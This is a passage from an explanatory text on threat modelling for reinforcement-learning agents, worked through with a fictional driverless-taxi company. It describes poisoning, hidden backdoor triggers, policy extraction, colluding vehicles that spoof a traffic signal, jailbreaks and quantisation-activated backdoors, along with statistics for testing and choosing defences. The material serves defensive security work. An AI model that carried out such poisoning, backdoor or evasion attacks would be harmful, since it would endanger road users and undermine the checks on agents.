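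The attack on the frozen robot can be classified in two ways within a single taxonomy. Users can't get timely access to the robot's services, which matches Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an availability attack. But the technique is altering inputs, which they call evasion, and their index for predictive systems lists evasion only under integrity.

### Why false positives don't carry over to actions

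Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to decisions with two outcomes. They left the extension to more outcomes as future work and warned that it would not be straightforward. An agent that chooses among four actions can make 12 different mistakes, since each correct action has three wrong alternatives, and nothing determines whether a mistake such as a needless turn is a false positive or a false negative.

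Reducing driving to a yes-or-no question doesn't make the rule work, because the classification then depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "Is there an obstacle?", a needless stop is a false positive and a collision is a false negative. As with the spam filter, the stop is then an availability violation and the collision is an integrity violation. If the question is "Is the road clear?", the needless stop becomes a false negative, the collision becomes a false positive, and the two classes swap. A spam filter avoids this because "positive" always means hostile input, whereas most of the things a car has to brake for aren't hostile.

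The rule also applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't distinguish a car that stops once for no reason from one that stops at every step, even though only the second is out of service.

Finally, counting errors requires knowing the right answer. Behzadan and Munir point out that a classifier's accuracy is easy to calculate from labels, whereas a chess program may receive no reward until the game is over. Many agents also keep some randomness in their actions after training, so an unusual action may be neither an error nor the result of an attack.

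The 2006 definition of availability applies better to agents, because it depends on whether the system has become unusable, regardless of which errors caused this. It still needs a threshold for "unusable", which varies with the agent's job.

### The dispute over forced policies

The two taxonomies written for reinforcement learning disagree most clearly about target-policy poisoning, such as training a car to drive on the wrong side of the road. Behzadan and Munir compare what the agent learned with what its designer intended, and here the two differ. Demontis and colleagues ask whether the agent can still do its legitimate job. The car can't, because the policy it learned is consistent but useless in the country where it has to drive.

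Both positions have odd consequences. Demontis and colleagues count a reward-poisoning attack that teaches a robot to go to the attacker's chosen location as an availability violation. If the attacker instead waits until training is over and steers the robot to the same place with false observations, the attack counts as an integrity violation. Their grid has no availability attacks at test time, so an attack's timing partly determines its class, regardless of the damage.

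The range of situations an attack affects can also make it hard to classify. Poisoning a self-driving car to fail only at roundabouts violates integrity, but the attack violates availability if the car fails everywhere. An attacker could extend the failures to junctions, then left turns, then motorways, and no published threshold marks where the class changes.

Behzadan and Munir's scheme doesn't put untargeted poisoning in a single class. An attacker who flips rewards doesn't care whether training never settles or settles on a bad policy. By their definitions, the first result violates availability and the second violates integrity, so the class depends on how the learning algorithm fails. For example, their 2017 attack on a Pong agent trained the victim towards a losing policy, which sounds like an integrity violation, but Demontis and colleagues describe it as a denial of service.

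### A rule for disputed cases

A threat model needs one answer per attack, and its author can get one by starting from what the owner relies on. The owner first writes down requirements that a log or an investigation could show to be broken. For a self-driving car they might be:

- Integrity: the car must not leave its lane without cause, drive on the wrong side or stop in a live motorway lane.
- Availability: the car must reach each decision within 0.1 seconds and move off within ten seconds when the road is clear.
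- Privacy: nobody outside the company may obtain the policy, the reward or the customers' recorded journeys.

An attack belongs to the class of the requirement that fails first, assuming nobody notices and intervenes. The author records any later failures separately, along with the harm they cause.

The integrity requirements here are all prohibitions, and the availability requirements are all duties with a deadline. When an attack freezes the warehouse robot, the robot's output is wrong and its job is undone at the same moment, but the robot has broken no prohibition, so the attack violates availability. The robot's owner does not prohibit standing still because a motionless robot in a warehouse endangers nobody. If an attacker stops a car on a motorway, the car breaks a prohibition at once and misses its ten-second deadline later, so that attack violates integrity first.

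| Attack | First loss | Later effects to record |
|---|---|---|
| Car taught to drive on the wrong side | Integrity | Collisions; the fleet is out of use once someone notices |
| Car taught to stand still at green lights | Availability | Blocked traffic |
| Robot unable to grasp | Availability, unless it damages something first | Delays further down the production line |
| Cars slowed, not crashed | Availability, if the owner set a journey time | Congestion for other drivers |
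| Robot frozen by an image | Availability | Whatever depended on the robot's next move |
| Stolen policy | Privacy | Attacks developed on the copy |

Under this rule, two forced policies can fall into different classes, which neither taxonomy allows for. The rule also moves the useless robot and the slowed cars out of the class Demontis and colleagues put them in. An author who uses the rule should record the survey's label too, because any comparison with the survey's counts will otherwise be wrong.

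The assumption that nobody intervenes matters most for poisoning. If testers catch the car that drives on the wrong side of the road before release, it never breaks a traffic rule, and the owner loses only the time needed to retrain it. If attacks were classified by that outcome, nearly every poisoning attack that testers catch would be an availability violation, however dangerous the policy.

A dormant backdoor is harder to classify. Until the trigger appears, the car breaks none of the requirements above, although Behzadan and Munir would say it lost its integrity in training. For a threat model, the solution is to classify the attack by what happens when the trigger appears. An auditor who finds an unused backdoor needs an extra requirement, such as that no outsider can switch on hidden behaviour.

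The rule can also fail to classify an attack. The decoy problems that slowed down coding agents left their programs correct. An owner who had set no limit on time or cost would find no broken requirement, which suggests that the owner's list of requirements is incomplete.

### Chained attacks

Suppose a competitor copies a driving policy in March by filming cars, and in June someone uses the copy to design a sticker that makes a car running the original policy drive off the road. The copying is a privacy violation, and the crash is a later integrity violation. Behzadan and Munir anticipated this sequence, noting that an attacker who knows an agent's internals can attack again more precisely. If the attacker instead trains a substitute policy on public data and takes nothing secret from the owner, the attack violates only integrity.

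Sorting by the first loss can send an attack to the wrong team. A company that sends privacy cases to its lawyers and integrity cases to its safety engineers might send the sticker attack to the lawyers. The first loss shows where the owner could have stopped the attack, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcome is. The later entries need their own severity ratings, and the company should decide how urgently to act based on the crash.

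Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, collect other links between attacks on machine learning models. Poisoning the training data can make membership inference easier. If the poisoned agent behaves normally, the owner's first loss is privacy, even though the attacker tampered with the data. By a database engineer's definition, the dataset has also lost its integrity. A threat model entry should therefore name the thing that lost the property. Barreno and colleagues made a similar separation in 2006, when they reserved "attack" for attacks on the learning program and "intrusion" for attacks on the computers it protects.

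Attacks can also interfere with each other. Wang and Luan cite work in which planting a backdoor made later model extraction less effective. An author who assumes that each step in a chain of attacks helps the next may overestimate the threat.

Xiong and colleagues observe that one attack can combine several characteristics. Listing every property an attack violates would avoid having to choose a single class, but it would also put most serious attacks in most classes. For example, an attack that makes a self-driving car run into a ditch violates integrity and availability, and also privacy if the attacker used a copied policy. Recording the order in which the violations occurred keeps such attacks distinguishable.

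### Colluding cars at a traffic light

Some attackers want a benefit for themselves and have no interest in harming the system. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) studied drivers who deceive a traffic signal to get home sooner. A trained agent controls the signal and counts approaching vehicles using the messages they send. Each colluding vehicle can claim to be several. Checking the certificate attached to each message would not stop a vehicle that carries several certificates.

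The colluders don't know the signal's policy, so they also use reinforcement learning. Each one observes the time, its next junction and the traffic there, including how many of its partners are nearby, and chooses how many vehicles to impersonate. Its reward is the negative of the average waiting time the colluders have just added. The colluders share a network that encodes the traffic situation, but each has its own network to interpret the result, because the same traffic affects vehicles differently depending on their routes. They also exchange messages, because two of them may need opposite lights at the same junction. The attack significantly reduced the group's total travel time, but the benefit shrank as the group grew.

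Suppose, for example, that a traffic signal gives a 20-second green to whichever road reports more cars. Five honest cars wait on the main road, and one colluder on the side road reports six cars. The colluder saves 20 seconds and the five honest cars lose 20 seconds each, for a net loss of 80 seconds.

The attacker's motive is gain, which is not itself a security violation. The city relies on the signal not to favour the emptier road, and that requirement fails as soon as the light changes, so the attack violates integrity. Demontis and colleagues agree, and class it as a target-state attack. Honest drivers then wait longer, which is a later loss of availability. Putting availability first could be defended under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, since other users no longer get timely service.

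Qu and colleagues describe an earlier study, published by Feng and colleagues in 2018, in which the attacker used the same kind of false message to try to maximise delay across the whole road network. A threat model that recorded only the access and the violation might treat the two attacks as the same. Their effects on traffic would differ, because the saboteur wants every junction to jam while the colluders need the signals to keep working. Colluders also have a reason to keep their group small.

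Motive and violation can also differ in the opposite direction. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block a rival's customers. The merchant wants sales, as the colluders want time, but the rival loses availability. For simplicity, their analysis assumes that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, though they say their arguments don't depend on it. The traffic light attack doesn't fit this assumption, because the colluder gains 20 seconds while everyone else loses 100.

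The motive should therefore have its own line in a threat model. It helps to predict how much the attacker will spend, how long the attack will last and whether the attacker cares about being noticed, but the owner can't use it to predict which property will fail.

### Misuse, and whether three classes are enough

Misuse enablement, the extra goal that Vassilev and colleagues list, means getting around an owner's restrictions on how people use a system. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot give an answer it was trained to refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one method developers use to train such refusals, so the attacker is working against part of a learned policy.

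A jailbreak could count as an integrity violation, since the designer intended a refusal and got an answer. It differs from other integrity violations in that the system does competent work for its user, and the harm usually falls on someone else. Suppose a passenger talks a driverless taxi into entering a street closed for a parade. The passenger gets what they wanted, and the car may steer perfectly, so a tester looking for bad driving would find none. Vassilev and colleagues add a practical reason for a separate class. The same techniques get around restrictions on many kinds of harmful use, so researchers can study the techniques without listing every harm.

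Papernot and colleagues' split between confidentiality and privacy has a similar justification. Putting both under "privacy" obscures the difference between a copied policy, which costs the carmaker money, and a leaked journey, which may show a stalker where a customer lives.

The best argument against adding classes is that each new one creates more boundaries to dispute. Three classes have three boundaries between them, four have six and five have ten. The boundary between misuse and integrity would be especially prone to dispute. Papernot and colleagues' remark about how close integrity and availability are could even support merging them, leaving one class for behaviour and one for information. That would end most of the disputes in the first table, but it would put an attack that stops a car from starting in the same class as one that makes it hit a pedestrian.

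Wang and Luan replace the three properties with four categories, based on whether an attack's influence runs from data to data, data to model, model to data or model to model. These categories suit an engineer tracing how a compromise spreads. They are less useful for stating the attacker's goal, because poisoning that makes a car stop, poisoning that makes it crash and a jailbreak all count as data to model.

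The three classes of integrity, availability and privacy are enough for an agent that takes only sensor readings and a destination, as long as each privacy entry names the person harmed. If an agent takes open-ended instructions from people its owner may need to refuse, the classification should include misuse as a fourth class.

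## Writing and testing a threat model for a driving agent

Suppose a company runs 400 driverless taxis on a dual carriageway, where they pick up passengers in lay-bys. A single policy keeps each taxi in its lane and merges it into traffic. The company trained the policy in a simulator bought from another firm, and retrains it every month on recordings that the taxis upload. The policy must make a decision every 0.1 seconds. If decisions stop arriving, a simpler program steers the taxi onto the verge and stops it. The company and the figures for its taxis and tests are fictional.

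### What the company has to protect

The threat model starts with what people rely on:

- Passengers and other road users rely on the taxi not to hit anything, leave its lane without cause or stop in a live lane.
- Passengers also rely on it to decide on time and to pull out within ten seconds when there is a clear gap.
- The company relies on rivals not having its policy or its reward.
- Customers rely on the company to keep their recorded journeys private.

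The company will already have a list of hazards from its safety certification, but this is only a starting point. Demontis and colleagues point out that vehicle safety standards such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600 do not cover attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity but not the weaknesses specific to AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers mostly accidental AI failures. The probabilities in a safety file can therefore be badly wrong under attack. For example, a camera that fails at random will rarely fail during the most dangerous half-second of a merge, but an attacker can time the failure to happen then.

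### Seven goals and the access they need

The threat model lists seven attacker goals. Each of the three kinds of violation can happen at two times, which gives six combinations. Privacy violations in use count as two goals because copying the policy harms the company, while identifying a journey harms a customer.

Each goal should be specific enough to test. "An attacker wants to fool the taxi" is too vague. "An attacker who can drive near the taxi, but knows nothing about its software, wants it to hit another vehicle while merging" states the goal, the capability and the knowledge, and a tester can check whether the collision happened.

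The attacker who targets integrity during training works at the simulator company, or has broken into it, and wants the taxi to swerve when a chosen signal appears. The attacker who targets availability during use is at the roadside and wants to trigger the fallback stop repeatedly.

An attacker targeting availability at training time wants next month's policy to keep the taxi in the lay-by even when the road is clear. The survey by Demontis and colleagues would classify this as state-specific poisoning and an integrity violation, but under the first-loss rule it is an availability violation, because a taxi waiting in a lay-by has broken no prohibition.

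This attacker may not need to break into anything, because the recordings show how other drivers behave around the taxis, and the attacker can be one of those drivers. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar cases outside driving. Users poisoned Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours, and attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both attacks depended on the model continuing to learn after release, as the taxis do.

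In the privacy entries, a rival tries to copy the policy by filming the agent's merges from a bridge. Another attacker has the policy file from a scrapped taxi and a recording of one journey, and wants to know whether the company trained the policy on that recording. A third wants to steal the training recordings from the upload server at training time.

### Ranking by harm and feasibility

The company calls a harm severe if someone could die, serious if the service stops or records of thousands of journeys leak, and limited if the company loses money or one customer's data leaks. An attack is easy if anyone near the road could do it, moderate if it takes skill or several vehicles, and hard if it requires breaking into a company.

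Many risk tables turn such labels into scores and multiply them. With harm and feasibility each scored from 1 to 3, repeated roadside stops would get 2 × 3 = 6 and a simulator backdoor 3 × 1 = 3, even though the backdoor could crash many taxis on the same day. The company therefore sorts by harm and uses feasibility only to break ties. Because this puts an unlikely disaster above stoppages that may happen every week, the company should use the ranking to decide what to test first, but should not delay easy fixes for lower-ranked threats.

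Cost is also a poor guide to whether an attack is feasible. Gu and colleagues separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and note that someone who wants to endanger a vehicle may be willing to spend a lot to delay a single action. A road marking that fools the policy might take months to design, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it in an afternoon.

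### What each measurement misses

| Measurement | What the tester calculates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that give the attacker the chosen result | Other damage, such as a crash in a different place |
| Loss of return | Return without the attack minus return under it | Late crashes, backdoors whose trigger is absent, all privacy attacks |
| Collision rate | Share of runs that end in a collision | Near misses, needless stops, all privacy attacks |
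| Time to collision | Gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed | Vehicles that never move, all privacy attacks |
| Missed deadlines | Share of decisions that arrive late | Wrong decisions, or decisions to do nothing, that arrive on time |
| Extraction fidelity | Share of states in which a copy picks the same action as the original | Whether the copy drives well, and leaks of training data |
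| Membership detection at a fixed false-alarm rate | Share of training records a test identifies while wrongly flagging, say, 0.1% of other records | Copied policies, and facts about the dataset as a whole |

Time to collision is useful because it can be calculated for every merge, even if there is no crash. If a taxi pulls out 30 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is 3 seconds. But a taxi that never leaves the lay-by has no vehicle closing on it, so it looks perfectly safe by this measure.

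The rate of missed deadlines doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 25 metres per second, a taxi that misses one deadline travels an extra 2.5 metres on its old decision. Ten misses in 1,000 decisions is a rate of 1% however they are spread, but scattered misses may do no harm, while ten in a row mean the taxi travels 25 metres without a new decision. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the longest run of misses and how late each decision was.

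A tester can also measure the wrong quantity. Gu and colleagues discuss an experiment on four attacks that flood an object detector with phantom boxes. Lowering the software's box limit from 300 to 10 reduced the count from 152–300 to 6–8. The software applies this limit after the slow step, so the lower count does not show whether the detector ran faster or whether the change defends against delay.

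If merging makes up 3% of decisions, a copy that never learned to merge could still match the original 97% of the time. Any competent policy will also agree with the original on an empty straight road. To measure fidelity, the company should count agreement only during merges and subtract a baseline, which is the agreement of a policy trained independently on public data.

Membership tests need many records that the company did not use in training, because very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure from a small sample. With 10,000 held-back journeys, a rate of 0.1% should produce about ten false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend auditing with "canaries", which are easily recognised artificial records that the developer adds to the training data and then tries to detect.

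### How many runs are enough

Suppose 300 attacked merges produce no collision. If the true collision rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at p = 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n independent runs without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Over 100 attempts, a 1% collision rate gives a 63% chance of at least one crash. If the company expects up to 100 attempts a year and wants the yearly chance of a crash to stay below 1%, it needs a collision rate below 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 runs without a collision. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of simulated driving, which is practical on many computers at once but not on a test track.

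The runs must also be independent. If the 300 merges took place in only ten lay-bys, and each lay-by always gave the same result, the company would effectively have ten observations, and the limit would be 26%. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about timing tests, where repeated measurements of one input show only the measurement noise.

The choice of attacker matters in the same way, because attackers from separate training runs can find different weaknesses. If the company trains 100 attackers, gives each one 300 test runs and sees no crashes, the 0.01% limit applies to the average crash rate over those 100 attackers. For attackers trained the same way but not yet tried, the company can only say that fewer than about 3% would cause a crash in 300 test runs.

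Testing new versions of the policy until one passes weakens the test. If ten versions each had a true collision rate of 1%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed a 300-run test. The company should fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of the versions that failed. One collision in 300 runs raises the limit on the collision rate to about 1.6%, and that collision still counts if the company restarts the test.

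Small declines take many runs to detect. If the share of prompt merges falls from 99% to 98% after an update, the company needs about 1,800 runs of each version for an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

These limits apply only to the conditions tested. If 15 of the 300 merges took place in rain, the limit for rain is 18%. If none contained a particular trigger, the runs give no information about that trigger. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A 5 × 5 patch of black or white squares has about 33.6 million versions, and testing each one once, at one per second, would take more than a year for that patch size in a single position.

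Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless one makes assumptions about the attack. They also describe backdoors, also called Trojans, that no test could detect even in principle, though nobody has shown that these are practical.

The company can still test how well its search finds triggers by planting 60 backdoors of various kinds in spare copies of the policy and having a separate team look for them. If the team finds all 60, the search probably misses fewer than 5% of backdoors of those kinds. Finding nothing in the real policy is then evidence that it has no backdoors of those kinds, but not evidence about other kinds.

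### Where the published defences are

The survey by Demontis and colleagues lists defences by the goal they oppose, which makes it possible to compare them with its catalogue of attacks. These are counts of the rows in its two tables:

| Attacker's goal | Attacks listed | Defences listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-minimising attack | 27 | 23 |
| Target-state attack | 9 | 3 |
| Backdoor | 5 | 1 |
| State-specific poisoning | 2 | 1 |
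| Target-policy poisoning | 9 | 3 |
| Untargeted poisoning | 1 | 5 |
| Policy extraction | 1 | 0 |

One more defence has no goal listed, and one of the 23 also covers untargeted poisoning. Of those 23, 20 deal with changed observations, so an engineer who picks a defence from the survey at random will most likely get one that keeps the return high when somebody alters the camera image. That defence does not match the taxi company's highest-ranked goal, in which a hostile driver changes the traffic without altering the camera image.

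Only two of the listed defences were tested on driving tasks, a straight road and an intersection. The survey's text also says that availability violations remain undefended, but its table lists nine defences against poisoning attacks that it classes as availability violations.

Some of the gaps have narrowed, with three backdoor defences appearing in 2026. PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, needs no access to the policy's weights or its training, so it suits a company that buys a finished policy. The taxi company would have to use a second simulator to produce the clean runs that PolicyGuard needs.

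Limits on tracked objects have now worked well against a published latency attack, but according to Gu and colleagues, the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the limits. In one experiment, a limit protected the step that matches objects between frames, but an earlier step that re-identifies them still took 10.85 seconds.

The survey states that no defence against policy extraction exists. It overlooks the 2020 work on policy ensembles that confuse an imitator, but defences are still very limited. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to language-model agents, divides defences into preventing extraction and proving ownership of a copy afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and detectors of suspicious queries. A rival watching the taxis from a bridge sends no queries at all, so the taxi company has to rely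 mostly on evidence of ownership.

### The completed threat model

The rows are in order of rank.

| Goal and access | Harm and feasibility | Measurement and pass threshold | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, in use: a hostile driver with an ordinary car makes a taxi crash while merging | Severe, easy | No collision in 30,000 simulated merges against 100 new attackers, or in 300 merges on a track; time to collision above 2 seconds in 99% of runs | Training against hostile drivers; separate emergency braking |
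| Integrity, in training: someone with access to the simulator's code plants a backdoor | Severe, hard | A search that found all 60 planted backdoors finds none in the release | A second simulator from another supplier |
| Availability, in use: a person at the roadside keeps triggering the fallback stop | Serious, easy | Missed deadlines rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, never three in a row; the taxi resumes within two minutes | Limits on tracked objects; remote restart |
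| Availability, in training: drivers influence the recordings so that the next version stays in the lay-by | Serious, moderate | Prompt merges at most 1 percentage point below the last approved version | Limits on data from any one place; return to the last approved version |
| Privacy, in training: a thief takes recordings from the upload server | Serious, hard | Hired testers who break in find no readable recordings | Encryption; early deletion |
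| Privacy, in use: a rival with a camera copies the policy | Limited, moderate | Fidelity during merges at most 5 points above that of an independent policy | Evidence of ownership |
| Privacy, in use: someone with the policy file and a recording checks whether it was in the training data | Limited, hard | At most 1% of training journeys detected at 0.1% false alarms | Differential privacy for each customer |

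If the fallback program ever stops a taxi in a live lane, that counts as an integrity failure, and the goal moves to the top of the table. The company should also move the last row up if its passengers include people in hiding, for whom exposure could be fatal.

For the last row, differential privacy with ε = 2 per customer would limit detection to e² × 0.1%, or about 0.7%, which meets the threshold. Organisations often choose much weaker settings. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. At that value the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee, so only an audit can show how much leaks.

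### Testing only the attack a defence was built for

A defence can pass all its designers' tests and still fail against the kind of attack in the first row of the table. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that CAMP, a defence against manipulation of the environment, had no effect on attacks by other agents trained to obstruct the victim.

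Testing against one type of attack is not enough either if the attacker can adapt. Gu and colleagues describe a system that handles easy images on the device and sends difficult ones to a shared server. Attackers altered images so that the device would send nearly all of them. Researchers tried 12 ways of cleaning up the images first, including compression and blurring. Once the attacker accounted for the cleaning, all 12 failed, and at least 99.8% of the attacked images went to the server again.

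Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the people who propose a defence also try to break it. They add that this is slow and difficult, so new defences often look strong at first. The taxi company could pay a separate team for each successful attack, since its own engineers have little reason to want their defence to fail.

### Counting simulator results as road evidence

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes to what an agent observes from changes to how its environment responds. A simulator differs from a road in both ways. A slight error in the simulated camera images matters only when it changes the policy's action, whereas an error in the simulated friction means the taxi ends up in a different place even when the policy picks the same action.

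Replaying real camera recordings can therefore reveal problems with the images but not with the friction. A taxi travelling at 25 metres per second stops in 39 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but it needs 63 metres on a wet road that allows only 5. A merge that leaves 50 metres for stopping would pass in a dry simulator and end in a crash in the rain.

Demontis and colleagues note that the CARLA simulator simplifies both the sensors and the vehicle's movement. They recommend adding real-world tests and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actual computer runs on simulated inputs. The company should report its 30,000 simulated merges and its 300 track merges separately, because combining them would give a limit of 0.01% based almost entirely on the simulator.

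It should also test the exact software that goes into the taxis. Engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to make it smaller. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an attacker prepared a language model that looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantisation. Nobody seems to have shown this for a driving policy, but testing the quantised version takes little more effort than testing the original.

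### When one defence weakens another

The fallback stop protects passengers from late decisions, but the person at the roadside can trigger it deliberately. Gu and colleagues describe the same problem in programs that check a model's output and refuse to act when the check is inconclusive, since an attacker can cause refusals on purpose.

Limits on computation can also hurt legitimate use. In the system with the shared server, a cap on the total number of unverified requests cut the slowest 1% of response times during an attack from about 1.7 seconds or more to about 85 milliseconds. But with the cap, the server also refused 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%. In another test, a defence that removes phantom objects barely affected tracking accuracy at a cautious setting, but the most aggressive setting cut the accuracy score from 57 to 15. A taxi that loses track of real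 cars is more likely to hit one, so a setting that passes the availability row could fail the integrity row.

Deleting the recordings early is the company's main privacy protection against the thief, but it makes integrity attacks harder to investigate. If a poisoned update gets through, investigators can sometimes trace it to the training records that caused it, a method Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics, but only if the company still has those records. It could keep encrypted copies for a few months and require two people to unlock them, though if an attacker waits longer than that, the records will already have been deleted.

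Some defences work against more than one attacker goal. Differential privacy, for example, also makes poisoning with a few records harder, but the company would have to use the merging tests to measure how much it reduces the agent's performance.

Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring all the properties together for every new defence. Suppose version A crashes in 0.5% of attacked merges and makes four needless stops per 1,000 kilometres, version B crashes in 1% and makes one, and version C crashes in 1.2% and makes five. The company can discard C, because A and B are each better on both measures. To choose between A and B, the company must judge how many extra needless stops it would accept to prevent one crash, though all three versions would fail the 0.01% threshold.

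The company needs to repeat every test in the table for each monthly update, because retraining can undo any of the earlier results. If an update fails, keeping the previous version on the road is usually safer, unless the update was meant to fix a weakness that attackers already know about.
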